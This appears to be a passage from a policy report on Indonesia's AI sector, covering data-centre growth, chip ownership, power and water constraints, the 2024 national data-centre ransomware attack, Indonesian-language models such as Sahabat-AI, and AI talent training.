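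The longer plan, to pass 3 GW by 2030, is only slightly easier, because companies would have to add about 600 MW a year, more than everything now in operation. The five-year national development plan aims to raise data centre capacity from 0.74 watts per person in 2024 to 6.87 in 2029, according to Antara News' *Indonesia to develop data center ecosystem through 2030* (2026). The 2029 figure works out at about 2 GW in total. Komdigi's latest schedule puts "strengthening policy foundations" in 2027 and faster development of data centre zones in 2028, which is late for a 2029 target.

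Johor, the Malaysian state across the strait from Singapore, had 1,110 MW of data centre capacity in operation and 602 MW under construction in mid-2026, according to Foo. Its operating capacity was nearly twice that of all Indonesia. Johor was quicker than Indonesia to take Singapore's excess demand, and according to AMRO's *Data Center Boom in Malaysia* (2026), both American and Chinese investors see Malaysia as neutral ground. Indonesia could also claim to be neutral. Construction in Jakarta more than doubled in the first half of 2026, but from a much lower base.

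### The main projects

Large American cloud companies came first. Google opened a cloud region, a group of linked data centres, in Jakarta in 2020, and Amazon followed in December 2021 with a plan to invest $5 billion over 15 years. In 2024 Microsoft promised to invest $1.7 billion over four years, and it opened its region in 2025. In February 2026 it was still building in Karawang, east of Jakarta (Gorbiano and Forster, *Where AI lives*, 2026).

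Specialist developers account for the biggest announcements. BDx, another Singaporean company, launched a 640 MW project in West Java in September 2026. The first 120 MW should open in early 2027, according to *Singapore's BDx launches 640MW data center project in West Java* (Tasyarani, 2026). EDGNEX, from Dubai, is investing $2.3 billion in a site in Cikarang whose first phase was due in 2026. Digital Edge's figure of 500 MW in Bekasi is also for full development. Adding up such announcements gives a poor forecast, since less than a fifth of BDx's 640 MW has an opening date.

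Indonesian telecoms companies work on a smaller scale. Telkom, the state-controlled operator, has filled all 21.5 MW of IT capacity at its NeutraDC site in Cikarang and is considering an expansion, according to Telecompaper. Indosat and Nvidia announced a $200 million AI centre in Surakarta, Central Java, in April 2024. The clearest result has been GPU Merdeka, a cloud service through which Indosat's subsidiary Lintasarta rents out Nvidia chips.

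Data centre activity on Batam is concentrated in Nongsa Digital Park, a special economic zone that Noer and Putra describe as close to full. The Indonesia Investment Authority, a sovereign fund older than Danantara, is partnering on a campus there with DayOne, a Singaporean operator that began as part of China's GDS. M&T Advisory's *Data Center Investments and Opportunities in Indonesia* puts the project's 2025 funding at more than $400 million. DayOne has also contracted for about 450 MW of power for a second campus, in the Kabil industrial park, to be delivered in stages over 2026 and 2027. Indonesia and Singapore are considering the neighbouring islands of Bintan and Karimun for further sites.

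### Who owns the chips and who uses them

Domestic operators held about 10% of live data-centre capacity in early 2026, according to a BMI research estimate reported by TechNode Global. Foreign companies may own an even larger share of the most advanced chips. Epoch AI estimates that Oracle's Batam site has the computing power of 84,000 Nvidia H100 chips, although it contains fewer physical chips because it uses newer, faster models. Oracle owns that equipment and can rent it to customers in any country that US law allows.

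AI chips owned by an Indonesian company may be used by a foreign one. In November 2025 the Wall Street Journal reported that Indosat had bought about 2,300 Blackwell chips for roughly $100 million and placed them in a Jakarta data centre for INF Tech, a Shanghai AI company. INF Tech planned to use them for work in finance and health care. It could not have bought the same chips for its offices in China.

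The arrangement appears to have been legal under the US rules of the time. The US required a licence to send advanced chips to China, or to any company headquartered there, even if the company received them in another country. An Indonesian buyer needed no such licence, and renting out computing power online did not count as an export. A rule issued in the last days of the Biden administration would have capped the number of chips that countries such as Indonesia could import, but the Trump administration withdrew it in May 2025. The Trump administration did warn cloud providers that they could need a licence if they knew a Chinese customer was training models for military use.

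Renting chips to a foreign tenant is ordinary business for Indosat, and the rent helps pay for expensive equipment. It also exposes the company to changes in US policy, as members of Congress have tried to bring remote access under export law. Indonesian researchers cannot use the chips while a foreign tenant is renting them. The proposed Sovereign AI Fund could pay for computing reserved for local users, but it has no published budget.

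### Electricity, water and cables

Coal plants produce well over half of Indonesia's electricity, so large data centres can add to emissions through the power they use. Digital Edge's campus in Bekasi has a full IT load of 500 MW. The company aims for a power usage effectiveness (PUE) of 1.25, the ratio of the site's total power to the power that reaches its servers. At full load, the site would therefore draw 625 MW, with most of the additional 125 MW used for cooling.

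With 500 MW of computing equipment and a PUE of 1.25, the site would draw 625 MW at full load and use 5,475 GWh a year. Servers rarely run at full load, and at 80% the site would use 4,380 GWh, nearly twice the figure Suro gives for all of PLN's data centre customers. If Java's grid releases about 0.8 tonnes of carbon dioxide per megawatt-hour, generating that electricity would release 3.5 million tonnes a year. With a PUE of 1.5, which is easy to reach in a hot and humid climate, the total would be 4.2 million tonnes.

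Operators can buy certificates for renewable power, but these don't change the fuel that nearby plants burn. Tasyarani (2026), in *Limited green energy access stalls RI's AI data center push*, reports that a shortage of clean electricity is slowing the development of AI data centres. In response, Komdigi plans to locate AI training in Kalimantan, Papua and other regions with renewable potential, and to keep inference near Jakarta. This division makes technical sense, but w.media doesn't expect large-scale hydropower from Papua until the 2030s, after the plan ends, and about 99% of the capacity that PLN has connected is on the Java-Madura-Bali grid.

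Developers have asked PLN for 30 GW of power, about fifty times the capacity of the data centres now operating, and the requests grew by half in less than a month, according to Radar Digital's *Indonesia* (2026). Many of these projects will never be built. BloombergNEF's *Powering the Data Center Boom* (2026) surveys ways to reduce such queues, including requiring developers to prove that a project is mature and to make a financial commitment. PLN would like data centres to invest in power plants with it or build their own, which could mean more gas-fired power in Indonesia, as elsewhere.

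The price data centres pay for electricity is also disputed. Republika's *Subsidi Listrik Data Center Tembus Rp 8 Triliun di 2026* (2026) puts their electricity subsidy at 8 trillion rupiah, about $445 million. Spread over the 2,378 GWh in PLN's count, that would be some 3,400 rupiah per kilowatt-hour, more than twice what large customers pay for power, so the two figures almost certainly do not cover the same customers and period. Even a much smaller subsidy would be hard to defend when most of the beneficiaries are foreign companies. Alperklinas, a power industry association, wants data centres to pay a tariff that reflects the full cost of supply (Novalius, 2026, *Listrik Data Center Diusulkan Tak Lagi Pakai Tarif Biasa, Ini Skema Barunya*). This would remove one of Indonesia's attractions for investors.

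Water is a more local problem, and Global Voices' *AI-ready data centers are booming in Indonesia but water woes loom* (2026) treats it as a growing one. By one common average, evaporative cooling uses around 1.8 litres of water per kilowatt-hour of IT load. At that rate, the Bekasi campus would use some 6 billion litres a year. Closed cooling loops need far less water but usually more electricity. Greater Jakarta already pumps so much groundwater that parts of it are sinking, and Batam depends on reservoirs refilled only by rain.

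Much of Indonesia's international internet traffic passes through Singapore. Batam benefits because a short cable connects its data centres to one of the world's best-connected cities, but a fault or dispute on that route would affect services far beyond Batam. The government wants more varied routes, and two newer Pacific cable systems, Echo and Bifrost, include links from Indonesia towards North America. Builders also report construction delays and trouble importing equipment (Khalisha, 2026, *Indonesia's data center push gains ground, but faces execution test*). Engineers who can run dense, liquid-cooled clusters are scarce too, and Komdigi is encouraging operators to train them with universities.

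### The 2024 attack on the national data centre

The state's own computing capacity failed badly in June 2024. Ministries had been moving their systems into temporary national data centres while the government built a permanent one. On 20 June, attackers used Brain Cipher ransomware to encrypt data at the temporary centre in Surabaya, run by a Telkom subsidiary, and demanded $8 million. The government refused to pay.

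The attack hit 282 central and local government bodies. Queues formed at airports as immigration systems went down, and applicants for a university scholarship had to upload their documents again. The immigration systems were restored by moving them to Amazon's cloud. The lack of backups did more lasting damage than the break-in. The head of the national cyber agency told parliament that only about 2% of the data at the Surabaya centre was backed up. The centre had offered agencies a backup service, but it was optional and many had not paid for it.

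In early July the attackers apologised and released the decryption key without payment. The director general responsible for the centre resigned. Budi Arie Setiadi, the minister who had signed the AI ethics circular six months earlier, stayed in office although SAFEnet petitioned for him to resign.

The government then made backups compulsory for every agency and ordered an audit of its data centres. In May 2025 prosecutors named five suspects in a corruption investigation into contracts for the temporary centres. The permanent centre in Cikarang, which officials had hoped to open in 2024, was still going through security checks in 2025. Regulation 71/2019 had kept the agencies' data inside Indonesia, as intended, but had not ensured that the data was backed up.

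## Indonesian-language models and the training of AI specialists

Indonesians speak more than 700 languages, but most of the text available there for training language models is in Indonesian, the national language. *LoraxBench* (Aji and Cohn, 2025) puts Javanese at 91 million speakers, Sundanese at 32 million and Madurese at 17 million. People use these languages mainly at home and among friends, and write in Indonesian at school and work.

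### Why the regional languages are hard

*IndoNLG* (2021), a project on generating text, concluded that the amount of training text affects how well a model writes a language more than how well it understands it. The project's corpus was at first only about 0.5% Sundanese. Adding Sundanese pages from Common Crawl, a public archive of the web, raised the share to about 2%. Writing still depends more on the amount of training text in the best models of 2026.

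Everyday usage adds to the difficulty. A message such as *gue udah otw* ("I'm already on my way") combines Jakarta slang, a clipped Indonesian word and an English abbreviation. Javanese also uses different words at different levels of politeness. For example, "me" is *aku* among friends but *kula* when talking to a parent or boss. In Aji and Cohn's parallel texts, only 2,130 of the 3,621 distinct words in the formal Javanese version also appeared in the casual one. A model trained on Javanese from social media may therefore produce fluent text that would be rude to a parent or boss.

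Language models process text in pieces called tokens. The software that splits the text, called a tokeniser, keeps a word whole only if the word was common in the text used to build the tokeniser. The English word "after" is normally one token. Its polite Javanese equivalent, *sasampunipun*, might be split into five, *sas-amp-un-ip-un*, which mean little on their own. The model then has to work out the word's meaning from these fragments, and the extra tokens make the text slower and more expensive to process.

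This problem has largely disappeared for Indonesian itself. *DeepSEA* (Han, Mishra and colleagues, 2026), a Google benchmark for 12 Southeast Asian languages, found that the tokenisers of GPT-5, Gemini 3 Pro and Gemma 3 handle Indonesian almost as efficiently as English. Tokenisation is now least efficient for languages with their own scripts, such as Lao.

### Datasets and tests

Two groups released broad test suites for Indonesian in 2020. IndoNLU, by Wilie and colleagues, has 12 tasks, such as sentiment analysis, and came with a corpus of about four billion words. IndoLEM, by Koto and colleagues, has seven tasks and focuses more on grammar and discourse. Each group also trained a small language model, and both named theirs IndoBERT. The IndoLEM version was trained on only about 220 million words but beat multilingual models on most of the suite's tasks.

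NusaX (2023) extended this work to ten regional languages. Native speakers translated the same 1,000 Indonesian sentences into each language, and every sentence is labelled as positive, negative or neutral in sentiment, so researchers can measure how much accuracy a model loses when only the language changes. NusaCrowd (2023) brought together 137 scattered datasets and provided standard software for loading 118 of them.

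IndoMMLU (2023) tests knowledge with 14,981 exam questions, from primary school to university entrance. GPT-3.5, the model then behind ChatGPT, averaged about 53% and passed only at primary level. It was particularly weak in local languages and cultures. Cendol (2024) trained existing open models of 300 million to 13 billion parameters on about 50 million Indonesian and regional-language instructions. Performance rose by around 20%, but the models' knowledge of local culture remained limited.

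Global models have improved greatly since then. Han and colleagues used IndoMMLU's biology, chemistry and physics questions and had them translated into other languages of the region. Google's Gemini 3.7 Flash answered 86.3% correctly in a group of four better-resourced languages that includes Indonesian, and 86.1% in a group of eight that includes Javanese and Sundanese. These are group averages, so the result in any one language could be weaker, but the 0.2-point gap gives little sign of a general penalty for less-resourced languages.

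*Does System One Transfer?* (Fadli, Rusdah and colleagues, 2026) tested current models on NusaX using macro-F1, an accuracy measure that gives each class equal weight and has a maximum of 1. Without training examples, Claude Opus 5.5 scored 0.890 and GPT-6 Sol 0.867. IndoBERT scored 0.807 after training on NusaX examples. The gap was wider on a test of five emotions in seven languages, where Opus scored 0.770 and IndoBERT 0.659. NusaX has been online since 2022, so the commercial models' training data may include it. Its sentences are translations from Indonesian, which are probably easier than what a Javanese speaker would write unprompted.

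The same models are much worse at writing in smaller languages. *Text Generation in Low-Resource Languages Using Human-Curated Vocabularies* (2026) measured how much of their output was not in the requested language. When the models were given no examples to follow, Claude's off-target rate was 28% in Minangkabau (8 million speakers) and 54% in Acehnese (3.7 million). GPT's rates were 31% and 37%.

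### How GoTo and Indosat made Sahabat-AI

GoTo and the telecoms company Indosat launched Sahabat-AI ("close friends") on 14 November 2024, according to VOI's *GoTo Launches Open Source Friends-AI, Local LLM Supporting Regional Language*. The first release came in two sizes, with 8 billion and 9 billion parameters (the numbers adjusted during training).

Both versions started from foreign models. The 8-billion version began as Meta's Llama 3, which AI Singapore, a programme funded by Singapore's government, had already adapted to Southeast Asian languages under the name SEA-LION. GoTo and AI Singapore then continued the pretraining, in which a model learns to predict the next token in ordinary text. According to Featherless AI's *Sahabat-AI v1*, they used 50 billion tokens, a large part of them Indonesian, Javanese and Sundanese. Meta had trained Llama 3 on more than 15 trillion tokens, so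 the extra 50 billion added about 0.3%. The 9-billion version is based on Google's Gemma 2.

Instruction tuning then taught the model to answer requests. The model card, GoTo's *Llama3 8B CPT Sahabat-AI v1 Instruct*, lists 448,000 pairs of instructions and answers in Indonesian, 98,000 in Sundanese, 96,000 in Javanese and 129,000 in English. Some were synthetic, and native speakers helped to select others from public collections. Tuning took about four hours on eight Nvidia H100 chips, and alignment, which steers a model towards preferred answers, took another two. Renting the chips for that long would cost a few hundred dollars at most. Pretraining was the expensive part, and Meta had paid for most of it.

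GoTo's own tests used SEA-HELM, a benchmark for Southeast Asian languages with tasks such as translation and summarising.

| Model | Indonesian | Javanese | Sundanese |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 51.9 | 47.6 | 38.1 |
| SEA-LION v2.1 8B | 54.6 | 48.0 | 38.1 |
| Sahabat-AI 8B | 57.2 | 56.5 | 47.5 |
| Gemma 2 9B | 63.4 | 56.5 | 49.2 |
| Sahabat-AI 9B | 64.2 | 64.4 | 54.9 |

Local training helped with the regional languages. Sahabat-AI 9B beat Google's unmodified Gemma 2 by eight points in Javanese and almost six in Sundanese, but by less than one in Indonesian. The choice of base model mattered about as much. Gemma 2 matched Sahabat-AI 8B in Javanese and beat it in Sundanese and Indonesian.

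In June 2025 GoTo and Indosat released a 70-billion-parameter version of Sahabat-AI, which added Balinese and Batak. They also put a chatbot into GoTo's payment app, GoPay, and planned to use the model for food search and customer support, according to DealStreetAsia's *Indonesia’s GoTo, Indosat launch updated version of AI model Sahabat-AI*.

Anyone can download the models, but they are open source only in a loose sense because their licences restrict some uses. The 8-billion-parameter version carries Meta's Llama 3 licence, and the 9-billion-parameter version carries Google's Gemma licence. According to the model card, the developers did not align the models for safety, and users are responsible for doing so. *IndoSafety* (2025) tested ten models, including Sahabat-AI, and found that Indonesian-focused models often gave unsafe answers, especially in colloquial Indonesian and local languages.

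The early versions had more than 35,000 downloads by June 2025. By May 2026, monthly downloads of the 8-billion-parameter chat model had fallen to 185, although newer versions had replaced it by then and a single download can serve an app with many users. *Culturally-Nuanced Story Generation for Reasoning in Low-Resource Languages* (2025) describes training the model to write endings for short Javanese and Sundanese stories.

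GoTo now calls its models GoTo-AI. In October 2026 it released a 27-billion-parameter model for Indonesian and four regional languages, according to The Jakarta Post's *GoTo unveils open-source local language AI model at Bali Tech Week* (2026). Telkom launched its own AI models the same month.

### Does Indonesia need its own models?

Governments and companies that back national models often speak of "sovereign AI", meaning domestic systems that reduce dependence on the United States and China. In *Indonesia's Sovereign AI Play*, Osawa ranks Indonesia among the most active countries in this movement. Supporters argue that local models serve regional languages better, keep control within the country and cost less to run.

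The language argument was stronger in 2024 than it is now. In Aji and Cohn's tests across 20 languages, Sahabat-AI had a slight edge, but regional models as a group had no clear lead. In *DeepSEA*, SEA-LION v4, which AI Singapore built from Gemma 3, scored 83.8% on maths problems in the eight less-resourced languages, compared with 83.6% for Gemma 3 and 96.4% for Gemini 3.7 Flash. Han and colleagues didn't include Sahabat-AI in this comparison, and different local training could do better. But further training adds less when a new base model can already process some Javanese.

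Global models are worst at writing in languages such as Acehnese and Minangkabau, and a national effort could still make a difference there. Sahabat-AI's 70-billion-parameter version covers neither language. It also leaves out Madurese, although it covers Batak, which has several times fewer speakers. Companies start with the languages that have the most text or customers, so smaller languages will probably depend on public money.

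Local control is a better argument for some users. A hospital or ministry may not want to send patient records or internal documents to a server in the United States. IT Brief Asia reports that Sahabat-AI runs only on computers in Indonesia or on users' own servers. But a ministry could run Gemma or a Chinese open model on the same computers and keep its data just as private. Meta or Google could not easily take back a model that Indonesians have already downloaded, but GoTo still relies on foreign developers for its next base model and on Nvidia for chips.

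Whether an organisation should run its own model or pay for each request depends on how heavily it uses the model. According to Gizmologi, the 70-billion-parameter version runs on two H100 chips. This is plausible, because the parameters take up about 140 gigabytes at the usual precision and two such chips hold 160. If each chip rents for $2.50 an hour, running the pair all year costs about $44,000. Fadli and colleagues paid roughly $10 per 1,000 sentences to classify text with Claude Opus 5.5. At that price, $44,000 would pay for more than four million classifications, or about 12,000 a day for a year. A bank with more messages than that to classify could save money by running its own model, while a small company would be better off paying for each request.

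For simple tasks, a much smaller system may be enough. Fadli and colleagues also tested Jev, a commercial model that only chooses between set answers and costs less than two cents per 1,000 decisions. It scored 0.871 in Javanese but 0.514 in Buginese, which is less like Indonesian. A basic statistical classifier matched Jev in Buginese with 25 labelled sentences. In the other nine regional languages of NusaX, 500 labelled sentences were not enough to match Jev reliably.

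These results suggest that public money would be better spent on text, recordings and tests for neglected languages than on another general chatbot. Good data would improve any model Indonesians use, including foreign ones, whereas Sahabat-AI's first versions were out of date within a year. Building models locally also trains engineers, a benefit that scores don't measure, but the model card for Sahabat-AI 8B credits more people at AI Singapore (28) than at GoTo (ten).

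### The target of 100,000 a year

Most of the 100,000 people a year that the roadmap white paper aims to train would not build AI, so meeting the target might not fix this shortage. Azhar reports that 70% would be end users and 30% developers, and that 30% of the developers would be specialists and the rest practitioners. That makes 70,000 end users, 21,000 practitioners and 9,000 specialists a year. The government also wants 20 million citizens to be AI-literate by 2029.

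Komdigi runs the AI Talent Factory to train developers. It started in August 2025 with Brawijaya University in East Java, and its first group had graduated by December, according to VOI's *Komdigi Promotes National AI Talent Strengthening through the AI Talent Factory Program*. Gadjah Mada University (UGM) and the Sepuluh Nopember Institute of Technology (ITS) joined next. Students work on practical problems with mentors, and Komdigi wants to connect graduates with employers.

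UGM's *Indonesia Launches AI Talent Factory Workshop* reports that a workshop in April 2026 brought together 98 students and 28 mentors from the three universities. If all 98 students became specialists, they would make up about 1% of the annual target. At the workshop's ratio of one mentor to 3.5 students, training 9,000 students at a time would take about 2,600 mentors. Komdigi cannot expand the format that far without many more qualified mentors.

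One workshop covers only some of the people in training. Computer science departments produce graduates every year, and Indosat and Nvidia opened an AI centre with UGM in August 2026. Komdigi's Digital Talent Scholarship has offered free courses to the public since 2019, and elevAIte, which Komdigi runs with Microsoft, aimed to reach a million people. Short courses on this scale could easily produce 70,000 AI users a year, but they are unlikely to produce people who can train a language model. Komdigi should therefore report specialists separately from users. Otherwise it could announce that it had met the target while the shortage of specialists remained.

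In *ASEAN AI Governance Roundtable #3*, Koh cites an estimate that Indonesia will need about nine million digital workers of all kinds by 2030 and fall 2.5 million short. Closing that gap would require training about 1.3 million people a year.

In *Kajian Strategi Pengembangan Talenta AI di Indonesia*, a study for Komdigi, Pahlevi, Nugroho and colleagues (2026) say the training of AI specialists is held back by too few qualified teachers, limited computing infrastructure, low research spending, courses that don't match what employers need, and weak basic skills in science and mathematics. In the OECD's 2022 PISA tests, only 18% of Indonesian 15-year-olds reached basic proficiency in mathematics, against an OECD average of 69%.

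### AI and coding in schools

Since the 2025–26 school year, schools have been able to offer coding and AI as an optional subject from the fifth grade. Making it optional was realistic because many schools have neither a suitable teacher nor enough computers. Pupils can learn some basics without a device, for example by writing instructions on cards for a classmate to follow, but they cannot train or test a model that way.

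However, well-equipped city schools are the most likely to offer the subject. Koh notes that efforts to bring AI into the curriculum are still small and uneven, and that access to infrastructure is worse outside the big cities. The government began sending interactive screens to schools in 2025, but a shared classroom screen does not give each pupil a computer to practise on, and AI services also need a reliable internet connection.

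In 2026 seven ministries signed a joint decree on digital technology and AI in education, in and outside formal schooling. Its guidelines for teaching and using AI are based mainly on children's age and readiness. This kind of decree directs the ministries that sign it and the schools under them, so it does little to control which chatbots a child uses on a phone at home.
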